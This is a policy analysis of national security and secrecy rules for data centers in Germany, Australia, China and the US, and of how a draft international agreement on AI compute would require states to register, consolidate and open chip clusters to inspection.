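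Germany's law implementing NIS2, which took effect in December 2025, has a stricter category for "critical installations". An ordinance in force since 2022 set the threshold for a data center that houses other companies' equipment at 3.5 megawatts of contracted power, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power. The operator must run systems that detect attacks and regularly prove to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) that it is complying. It must also tell the BSI where the installation is, so the German register would be a much better basis for a declaration than ENISA's. A separate German act on physical protection, adopted in 2026, follows the EU exemption and leaves most data center duties to the cybersecurity law.

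Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, may pass on what operators have reported only if doing so would not harm the operator's legitimate interests or essential security interests. Germany punishes leaks mainly under its general criminal law. An official who endangers important public interests by revealing a secret learned on duty can get up to five years in prison. Passing state secrets to a foreign power carries much heavier sentences. But information counts as a state secret only if disclosing it would seriously threaten Germany's external security, so the address of a commercial data center is very unlikely to qualify.

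### Australia

Australian law classes a data center by its customers rather than its size. Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, most recently updated in June 2026, applies to a list of critical assets that includes hospitals, ports and banks. Amendments in 2021, available in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber laws, added "a critical data storage or processing asset" to the list. A commercial data center qualifies if its operator knows that it mainly serves government bodies or that it handles important data for the operators of other critical assets.

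A data center operator cannot always tell what its customers store. In Australia, a hospital or port that learns a commercial provider is handling its "business critical data" must therefore take reasonable steps to tell the provider as soon as practicable. In the Cyber Policy Portal's 2021 text, the penalty for failing to do so is 50 penalty units, each worth a little over A$300. The Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment* (2024) extended the rules to systems in which critical companies store such data themselves.

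The act might therefore not cover a gigawatt site that only trained models for a foreign AI company, but it would cover a small server hall for a state health department. That is sensible for protecting Australian services, but it makes the act a poor starting point for counting AI compute.

The operator of a critical data center must report who owns and controls it, where it is and how it runs. The operator must also have a written program for managing cyber, personnel, supply chain and physical risks, and must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, half the time the British bill would allow. According to the Cyber Policy Portal's outline of the act, the government can also demand documents, assess a site for national security risks and step in during a serious cyber incident, and a minister can order an operator to act or refrain from acting.

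Australia's Department of Home Affairs keeps the register of critical assets, and the act forbids it to publish the register. A wider secrecy rule covers "protected information", which includes what officials learn by using their powers, a company's risk management program, and even the fact that a minister has privately declared an asset to be critical, according to *Protected information*, a guide from the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC). According to CISC's factsheet on the same rules, the secrecy is meant partly to keep hostile parties from using the information to do harm and partly to protect the company's business.

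Section 45 makes it an offense to record, use or disclose protected information without authorization. The Australian Government's original text set the maximum penalty at two years in prison, 120 penalty units, or both. Unlike the American statute, section 45 applies to company staff as well as officials. It also applies to Australians abroad, so an Australian engineer who gave protected details to a treaty inspector in Geneva would risk prosecution. Section 47 of the Australian Government's 2018 text generally prevents courts and tribunals from ordering anyone to produce the information.

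That text allowed disclosure with the consent of the company concerned, or where another federal law required or authorized it. Treaties do not change Australian domestic law by themselves, so Parliament would have to pass an act authorizing a declaration. Such an act would fit the existing exception, so Parliament could leave the offense unchanged.

### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure in 2021. They cover important networks and information systems in sectors such as communications, energy, finance and defense technology, if damage or a data leak could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest. The regulations do not classify all data centers as critical or set a threshold in megawatts. Each sector's regulator writes rules for identifying critical systems, applies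 them, and reports the results to the operators and the Ministry of Public Security. There is no public list of the systems identified.

The operator of a critical system must have a dedicated security team and run background checks on its head and key staff. It must also assess its security at least once a year, report major incidents, and submit purchases for government review if they might affect national security. Suppliers have to sign confidentiality agreements.

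Officials and security contractors may use what they learn through this work only to protect cybersecurity, and may not leak it. Read literally, this rule would stop a regulator from putting that information into a treaty declaration. The British bill similarly ties information sharing to cyber resilience. The regulations also ban probing a critical system for vulnerabilities without permission, and police can detain an offender for up to 15 days even if the act is not serious enough to be a crime. Anyone who installed or tested monitoring equipment for a treaty body would therefore want written approval first.

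The state secrets law, revised in 2024, is much broader. It covers economic development, science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy, and it sets three grades of secrecy. An agency can classify a data center's capacity if disclosure could harm national security or interests, but the capacity is not automatically a state secret. An official who leaks a secret can get up to seven years in prison. Giving state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign organization normally carries five to ten years, rising to life imprisonment or death in the gravest cases. China's supreme court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that concern the security and interests of the state, so a person can commit this offense by passing on facts that nobody had classified.

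China's secrets law allows agencies to give secrets to foreign bodies under state procedures, so the Chinese leadership could lawfully authorize a declaration. The leadership would probably face less resistance than a Western government, because Chinese companies have little power to refuse. But a Chinese engineer who contradicted the official declaration would take a far greater personal risk than one in Germany or the United States.

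### Secrecy that companies choose

In the United States, residents often encounter a company's secrecy contract before any security law. Before discussing a project, developers ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal what they learn. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports that University of Mary Washington researchers found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined, all of which had an existing, approved or proposed data center. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that developers used NDAs for four of the seven major projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials there knew of proposals more than a year before the public did.

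Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) follows a Louisiana resident who asked her mayor and several state legislators about a development near her. They had all signed NDAs, and none gave her an answer. On 23 February 2026 the governor announced that Amazon was building a $12 billion AI data center there.

Besides keeping officials quiet, some Louisiana nondisclosure agreements require the state to seek protective orders against public-records requests, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *NDAs have become central to the pursuit of Louisiana megaprojects*. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, objects in the article that this "turns public record laws on their head". The requirement also makes corporate secrecy harder to separate from official secrecy, because the government uses public resources to defend a company's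 confidentiality.

Residents mostly want to know how a data center will affect everyday things. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes a meeting in a school gym in Boyce, Louisiana, where people asked what a project would do to their water, power and environment. Officials and company representatives said an independent study had found the effects would be negligible. The crowd booed when they admitted they would not release it. The company also promised a closed-loop cooling system that would need less water, but without the study, residents could not check either claim.

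John, writing for the ACLU, argues that voters cannot judge officials who are not allowed to discuss a deal affecting local taxes, health and utilities. A critic quoted by Spotlight PA (2026) thinks that these officials become "accountable to the corporation" instead of to voters, and that weak regulation of data centers makes this worse because so much is left to private deals.

Many officials defend the agreements. Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, told reporters that companies do not want their information made public at any stage of the talks, and that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen". Developers add that they must comply with insider trading rules, since news of a very large investment might move a share price.

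The competition argument describes real incentives, but it works only because other places will sign these agreements. A statewide ban would put a state's towns on an equal footing with one another, though not with towns in the next state. The insider trading argument supports silence only until the company announces the project, so it gives no reason to withhold an environmental study afterwards. Neither argument concerns an attack on the site, so a government that wanted to keep the agreements for security reasons would need a different argument.

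Several local governments have limited nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* cites Big Rapids Township in Michigan, which forbids officials and staff from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or public funding. In Pima County, Arizona, all NDAs expire 90 days before a public body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose the details. Pima County's rule looks like a good compromise because companies can negotiate in private and residents still have time to object.

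State legislatures have moved more slowly. New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois had introduced bans but not passed them when AI Now wrote. Brechner News' *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements* reports a similar bill in Pennsylvania and a broader one in Wyoming that failed immediately. The Minnesota Legislature has a bill aimed at local officials, and the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026) would cover both state and local governments. Wisconsin's bill would ban the agreements but still protect trade secrets, so the number and type of chips would probably remain hidden.

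### Who can lift the secrecy

A company's contract is the weaker legal obstacle to a treaty. An NDA with a county binds only the people who signed it, so the national government can still demand the same facts under a statute. Confidentiality agreements also usually allow disclosures required by law. In practice, however, the government may not have the facts. American federal agencies have no general register of data centers, so the United States would need a law requiring companies to report them before it could declare its sites.

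When a state imposes secrecy, the government often already holds the information, but its own law limits what officials may do with it. Who can lift that limit varies by country. In the United States, the company that volunteered the information can usually allow its release by consenting in writing. In Australia, either another federal law or the company's consent would be enough. EU member states decide for themselves what their security allows them to share, and in China the central authorities decide.

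The table compares the regimes as they stood in late 2026.

| | Are data centers critical? | Main duties of operators | Who holds the list? | Main penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No federal sector of their own; partly under IT and communications; many states designate them | Few federal security duties; rules on foreign investment, data access and chip exports | No general federal register; CISA keeps a secret list of important organizations | Up to 1 year in prison for federal staff who leak protected submissions |
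| **European Union** | Yes, for providers above a size limit; in-house sites excluded | Manage risks; report incidents within 24 and 72 hours | ENISA lists providers; member states list critical entities | Left to national law |
| **Germany** | Yes; stricter rules from 3.5 megawatts for sites that house others' equipment | EU duties, attack detection, regular proof of compliance | BSI, including locations | Up to 5 years for officials who endanger important public interests; more for state secrets |
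| **Australia** | Yes, if they serve government or other critical operators | Register; manage risks; report the worst cyber incidents within 12 hours | Department of Home Affairs, which may not publish it | Up to 2 years, a fine, or both, for officials and company staff |
| **China** | Case by case, as sector regulators decide | Security team, staff checks, yearly assessment, purchase reviews | Sector regulators and the Ministry of Public Security | Up to 7 years for officials who leak state secrets; up to life or death for supplying them abroad |

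## What would proposed AI agreements require of states that host data centers?

No government appears to have proposed that states declare their AI compute, though governments discussed AI with each other throughout 2026. The detailed proposals come from researchers. The most complete is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. It would require each signatory to list its AI chips for an international body, gather them into sites that inspectors can reach, let inspectors monitor the chips continuously, and leave the sites visible to other countries' satellites.

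### Diplomacy in late 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A list of a country's data centers would have far more intelligence value than talks, so each side has reason to want the other's list and to withhold its own.

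When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for messages about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on the substance. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

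Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said of the meeting that both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

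None of these commitments concerns data centers. A government can report an incident or describe its testing methods without revealing where its chips are. American chip policy also still aims mainly to keep advanced chips from China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to them, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

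In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which assesses research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Both exclude military AI, and neither can require a state to report the chips in its data centers or admit inspectors.

### The draft agreement and its threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until it is safe to build. The draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which is much narrower than the White House's use of the word.

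The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus, so each could block any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations and coordinate inspections day to day.

The draft limits training, the process that creates or alters a model. It measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies had already released models that exceeded the upper limit, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

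Outsiders can't see a training run, so the draft controls the chips that could perform one. Article II defines a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it.

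The memory test lowers the limit for some chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Nvidia's H200 computes at the same speed as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s would make a covered cluster. This matters for China in particular because, according to Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under license.

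Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents mainly by calculating how long an illegal run would take. They assume the chips use a fast, low-precision form of arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed. Sixteen H100s would then need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with this many undeclared chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but a banned run would be impractical.

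The cost of the chips also influenced the choice of limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would exceed it. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They admit that a limit of 16 is already challenging to enforce, but say it might have to fall to eight.

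Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. A government might prefer to accept the chip register and refuse the research ban, but the register would then have to cover more and more ordinary computers.

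### The register and the duty to consolidate

Under Article V, each state would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every covered cluster in its territory, gather the clusters into declared facilities, and send the technical body a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects (the links between chips). The state would update the register at least every 90 days.

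Serial numbers would let inspectors compare the chips in a building with manufacturers' sales records and notice if a state had counted one chip at two sites. The interconnects between chips help show whether a cluster could train a large model. The registers that Britain, the EU, Germany and Australia keep or plan for security purposes are not designed to hold this much detail, and most states would need a new law to make owners report it.

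The 120-day deadline in Article V is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Under an appendix on finding chips, states are expected to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those between 16 and 100 within two years. A state could keep to this schedule and still miss the deadline. Negotiators would probably have to write the phases into the treaty itself, although Scher and colleagues warn that a phased approach would give states more time to hide chips.

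Owners would keep their chips but lose some control over where to put them. Large data centers could generally stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would need to be able to reach the sites quickly, for instance within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a state's chips were in too many places to monitor, the technical body could order the state to consolidate them further.

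Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction. These rules could make it harder to keep a service running, for example after a fire, when an operator might want to bring in servers from another site the same night. The draft allows emergency transfers for "safety or security reasons", which would probably cover a hospital's systems but might not cover a bank's customer service software.

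Consolidation would also make the chips easier to disable if a state broke the agreement, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. Article XII of the draft would let parties attack AI facilities as a last resort. The draft does not expressly forbid states from hardening their sites.

### Watching the chips at work

A register shows where chips are but not how their owners use them. The largest sites could carry out a banned run very quickly. On the same assumptions about speed, a site the size of Colossus 2 would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes, so an inspector who visited once a month would almost certainly miss the run.

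Article VII therefore requires states to accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used. The technical body would choose the methods. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could monitor the halls, and sensors could measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators might have to declare each job they run, and inspectors could rerun some jobs to check the declarations.

The technical body could also restrict the equipment itself. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one for users, which is called inference. With slow cables between groups of chips, a data center could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model. This kind of limit is important to Scher and colleagues' plan because they want existing AI services to continue.

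In August 2025, they thought existing models could do little to advance superintelligence through inference alone. Models have since become much more capable. If inspectors also had to check that nobody was using permitted models for banned research, they would need to know what customers were asking the models to do, which is far more sensitive than how much power a building draws.

Two parts of Article VII would worry an official responsible for critical infrastructure. If the technical body decided that its methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The body could also require mechanisms that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. The council could use these only if both Washington and Beijing agreed, but the two governments could still jointly shut down computers that hospitals in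 a third country relied on.

Sensitive sites would have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter rules for visits. Scher and colleagues recognize that military and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Some agencies will have more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI. But a secret AI project would most likely be in one of these agencies' buildings, and other states might see exempting these agencies as unfair. The draft leaves the details to the technical body.

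### Satellites, sudden inspections and whistleblowers

Article X covers violations outside the declared sites. States would monitor each other by national technical means, and each would make the usual arms control promise not to interfere with those means or defeat them through deliberate concealment. The draft defines national technical means to include "cyber" capabilities as well as satellites and aircraft. Read literally, this definition might require a state to tolerate some foreign hacking of its data centers, which its own security laws would require operators to prevent. The draft limits these methods to those consistent with generally recognized principles of international law, but states disagree about how those principles apply to cyber espionage.

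A party with credible information about a hidden site or a banned activity could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. In the meantime, officials from another state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting state would both have to approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

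The draft's rule for approving inspections is a serious weakness. The Executive Council must agree by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft would therefore expose Britain or France to surprise inspections more reliably than the United States or China, which have the most AI compute.

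Article X would also protect people who report violations by canceling any part of a nondisclosure agreement that prevented such a report, forbidding states from prosecuting them, and providing for asylum. China would have to add an exception to its law against giving secrets to foreign organizations, and Australia would have to add one to its offense of disclosing protected information. The protection would cover only credible, good-faith reports of violations or other serious dangers, so an engineer who sent inspectors the floor plan of a site that was following the rules could still face charges.

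### Designs that would reveal less

Other proposals try to verify compliance with less information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to locate AI compute. In one, inspectors could count chips in declared data centers, check a random sample against a registry, and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. States could start immediately, but the access inspectors need would make this politically difficult.

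Alternatively, chips could prove their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, which would time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 km away. Several such measurements would show roughly where the chip was without giving its address. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips secure enough for this were at least two years away. More advanced security features could eventually let a regulator control what a chip does without knowing where it is.

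Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, but a state can hide a data center among the tens of thousands not used for AI. They thought a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. A year later, the MIRI draft, which Scher also worked on, put the figure at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Neither figure comes from a test against a state trying to hide a data center. Like the MIRI draft, Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of data centers to make monitoring simpler.

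The six-layer scheme from Baker and colleagues would reveal less in another way. An operator would declare its work, preferably through technology that keeps models, data and code confidential, and the other side would receive the results of agreed checks. One check is to rerun part of a declared job on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. Another is compute accounting, in which sensors estimate the total work a data center has done and inspectors subtract the work they have verified. The operator passes if the remainder is too small for a banned run.

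How well inspectors can enforce a rule by accounting for chip use depends on how strict the rule is. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours (hours of work by one H100). A data center with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of them to rule out one banned run. If the rule instead banned using 5,000 chips for three months, which is closer to the scale that Baker and colleagues consider, a violation would take almost 11 million chip-hours, or 5 percent of the same site's capacity over that period. A treaty with looser limits could therefore rely more on sensors and less on foreign inspectors on site.

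The equipment for such checks would still be intrusive, since the host would have to let other states examine and install devices next to some of its most valuable machines. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices and several parties to approve any enforcement action the devices make possible. They also say that states could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A whistleblower program needs no such devices, but it works only if someone who knows about a violation reports it.

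### Who would learn what

The table sorts the main proposals by who would receive the information and how much access outsiders would have to the site. The first two are possible early steps from an appendix to the MIRI draft.

| Measure | Who receives the information | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report of the number of large data centers | Other participating states | Low: a number, with no addresses |
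| Yearly disclosure of locations and capacities | The United States and China, in confidence | Moderate: no access to the sites |
| No concealment from satellites (Article X) | Any state with the means to look | Moderate: no access, but some limits on building design |
| Location signals from chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Whoever runs the system | Moderate: a rough location, but chips need secure hardware |
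| Sensors and network taps (Baker and colleagues) | The verifying side, ideally results only | High: foreign-vetted devices inside the site |
| Register of chips (Article V) | The technical body, then the United States and China | High: exact locations and serial numbers |
| Challenge inspection (Article X) | Inspectors, then the Executive Council | Very high, but occasional |
| Continuous verification (Article VII) | The technical body, then the United States and China | Very high and permanent |

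The public would learn very little from any of these measures. The MIRI draft would require the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, though the body's director could publish details of tests on AI models if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

But confidentiality would not keep the information from a rival, because Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, and forbids it to filter or withhold anything. If Britain joined, China would get the location and serial numbers of every covered cluster in Britain, while Britain would have no equivalent right to see China's register. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that the two leading powers would insist on checking compliance themselves. That is plausible, but the arrangement gives other countries a reason to demand seats on the Executive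 Council or a less detailed register.

### Political will and smaller first steps

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information, that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI, and that governments could misuse some of its powers. They describe many of their numbers as guesses and write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart assume that it does, imagining a worldwide mobilization comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

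The draft's appendix sketches a gradual path, which it presents as one possibility, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the two powers would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The draft's examples of such infrastructure are power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems, so data centers would have to be added by name. In the second stage, the two powers would open secure channels between senior officials, notify each other before major training runs, and confidentially disclose each year the purpose, hardware, location and capacity of their most consequential AI systems. The third stage would add binding limits and tests of verification.

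Diplomacy in 2026 has produced rough versions of a few early items. The incident channel resembles the secure channels of the second stage, and the pledge on military decisions could be part of a joint declaration. The yearly disclosure would be a much larger step, because each government would have to tell the other where some of its most important data centers are. But it would require no inspectors, serial numbers or new technology, so two governments that wanted to try declarations could start with it.

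## Can a state keep data center locations secret from the public and still declare them to a treaty partner?

Rival governments have told each other where their most dangerous sites are while keeping those locations from the public. In 1991 the Soviet Union gave the United States the coordinates of its nuclear missile sites, and both governments promised not to publish them. An AI treaty could copy that arrangement. In Britain, for example, Ofcom's register would stay closed to journalists, and the treaty partner would get a separate list that it had to keep confidential.

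Such a duty protects a data center from everyone except the partner. For Britain or the United States, the foreign state most capable of spying on or sabotaging a data center is probably China, which would also have to be a party to the treaty. The proposed British limit on sharing information abroad would exclude China. How much a rival gains from a declaration depends on what it could have found out anyway, which is a great deal about the largest AI data centers but very little about a room with a few racks.

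### Who received earlier declarations

The 1991 exchange was part of START I, a treaty that cut the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries put the coordinates and site diagrams in a separate confidential agreement. An official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, explains that the United States did not normally classify such information about its own sites. But the Soviet government wanted to keep the information from the public. Soviet leaders gave their main adversary facts that they hid from their own citizens, probably because American satellites had already photographed the silos.

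The parties also agreed on what they could publish from the messages they sent each other about changes to their forces. Under the 1994 rules, which appear in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications*, either side could release most of the information after three months. The sender could block release indefinitely for some subjects, such as the movements of mobile missile launchers. Neither side could ever publish coordinates from these messages.

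New START, the 2010 successor treaty, let each country publish data about its own weapons but required both countries to agree before either released coordinates, site diagrams or the weapons' identifying numbers. *Where is the New START data* (2011), a commentary that urged Washington to publish more, saw no harm in that exception. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a government publish the number and total capacity of its data centers, so that voters could judge the agreement, while keeping the sites' addresses confidential.

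The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Countries send their declarations to the agency instead of exchanging them with rivals. Under the Additional Protocol, they declare their nuclear sites, research, equipment manufacturing and certain exports. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, describes how the IAEA and the United States protect this information. The IAEA gives it its highest level of confidentiality and limits it to people who need it. Congress exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act and barred officials from declaring anything classified, or anything of direct national security significance about sites linked to the defense or energy departments. The United States could insist on such exclusions because,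 as a recognized nuclear weapon state, it had no obligation to accept the protocol.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the treaty organization may require only the minimum information it needs, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. But member states also receive each other's declarations, which they must keep confidential, so a rival can read what a country has declared.

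India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, through several military crises. The lists give each site's latitude and longitude and are not shown to the public. No inspector checks whether they are complete. They are meant to support a promise not to attack the listed sites, since a government with the coordinates cannot easily claim that it hit a reactor by mistake.

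Who receives a declaration matters more than how strictly the treaty words its confidentiality clause. A list held by an agency like the IAEA reaches a rival only through a leak or a spy on the staff. Scher and colleagues cite START I as a precedent for their chip register. Their draft treaty includes a technical body that resembles the IAEA, but that body would have to pass everything to Washington and Beijing. This is less favorable to a third country such as Britain than START I was to its two sides, because each of them received the other's list in return for its own.

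### The leak of 2009

A confidential declaration can also become public by accident. In May 2009, a 266-page draft of the United States' first declaration under the Additional Protocol appeared on a government website, two months before the IAEA received the final version.

Two of the three agencies that collected the information had labeled their contributions "Official Use Only". The Commerce Department then used IAEA software to merge the contributions. The software stamped pages "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", a label with no legal force in the United States, and could not add an American one. According to GAO, officials would have had to print each page, stamp it by hand and scan it again. They did not think this was necessary because they assumed that nobody would publish the document.

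The president had to send the draft to Congress, and the cover message described it as "Sensitive but Unclassified". The House parliamentarian did not recall seeing that term in a presidential message. He read the message but not the draft, and concluded that the House could print an unclassified document. A clerk had doubts, locked the draft in a safe and asked four offices for advice. One was the IAEA's New York office, which correctly told her that each country decides whether to publish its own declaration. She then ordered the printing.

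The Government Printing Office put the file online on 7 May. Its staff checked page numbers and format but not the meaning of the text. The office's Inspector General found no wrongdoing at the office, because the House had sent the document without restriction.

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns against excessive secrecy, found the draft and republished it on 1 June. The federation's *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* reports that people around the world had downloaded tens of thousands of copies by the time the printing office withdrew the file. The office recalled the paper copies and locked about 670 of them in a safe.

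The draft listed hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities and included 14 diagrams. It gave the building and vault numbers where the Y-12 plant in Tennessee stored highly enriched uranium, along with the layout of that part of the building. Even so, the Energy Department did not increase security at any site. Operators of the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida were worried about its spent fuel pool, but they reviewed their procedures and judged them sufficient. Officials from the agencies involved said the leak did not appear to have damaged national security.

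The agencies that had prepared the document reached that verdict without formally assessing the damage. It is still believable, because they had removed the most dangerous information before the mistake, and most of what remained was already public in scattered places.

GAO and the Federation of American Scientists drew opposite conclusions from this. GAO accepted the officials' view that the draft was sensitive because it gathered so much information in one place. The federation, defending its decision to republish, replied that a document that does no harm when published is not sensitive in any meaningful sense. Both also reported concerns that had nothing to do with an attacker. The federation described a conversation in which an American official with the rank of ambassador feared that other countries would see how little the United States had told the IAEA and cut their own cooperation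 to match. GAO heard a related concern that other governments might press the IAEA to inspect American sites more rigorously.

An AI treaty would recreate the conditions that caused the 2009 leak. Owners, regulators, foreign ministries and perhaps legislators would all handle the list, and each country has its own secrecy labels. The draft agreement would also require updates at least every 90 days, while the American nuclear declaration is annual. The leak suggests that each country should give the treaty's secrecy label legal force before its officials compile the first list, and that the list should omit anything that would do serious harm if it leaked.

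### How far apart the two thresholds are

A British official who based a treaty declaration on Ofcom's register would need to do some arithmetic, because the bill measures data centers in megawatts and the draft treaty measures computing capacity.

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues. The rest of the server and the network switches also need power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centers, Epoch AI works out this overhead from data sheets for Nvidia chips and multiplies chip power by 1.74 for other companies' chips. The 1.74 comes from the specifications of a newer Nvidia server, so it can serve as a rough guide for the H100 too. On that basis, each H100 accounts for about 1.22 kilowatts of IT load, and a standard server with eight for just under 10 kilowatts. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s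 is then:

16 × 0.7 kW × 1.74 ≈ 19.5 kW

Two such servers draw about that much. One megawatt, the general British threshold, would power about 820 H100s, and ten megawatts, the threshold for a company's own in-house data center, would power about 8,200.

The H100 is no longer typical. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, as The Decoder reported, and the newer B300 brought in most of that revenue. Newer chips do more work each, so fewer are needed to reach the treaty threshold. At Colossus 2, for example, each chip accounted for roughly 2.15 kilowatts of IT power in August 2026 and did the work of about two and a half H100s, so seven of them would exceed the threshold.

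| | H100 chips | Newer chips, as at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed for 16 H100-equivalents | 19.5 kW | 14 kW |
| Computing capacity of 1 MW | 820 H100-equivalents | 1,175 H100-equivalents |
| 1 MW compared with the treaty threshold | 51 times | 73 times |
| Computing capacity of 10 MW | 8,200 H100-equivalents | 11,750 H100-equivalents |
| 10 MW compared with the treaty threshold | 510 times | 730 times |

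Each generation of chips gets more computing from a megawatt, so the gap will grow unless ministers adjust the British thresholds. Scher and colleagues expect that their own threshold might have to fall.

Suppose a university laboratory has 100 H100s in its own building. They draw about 120 kilowatts, so the university would have no duty to tell Ofcom about them. Under the draft treaty, Britain would have to declare them. The government would first have to find many such clusters without help from its critical infrastructure law.

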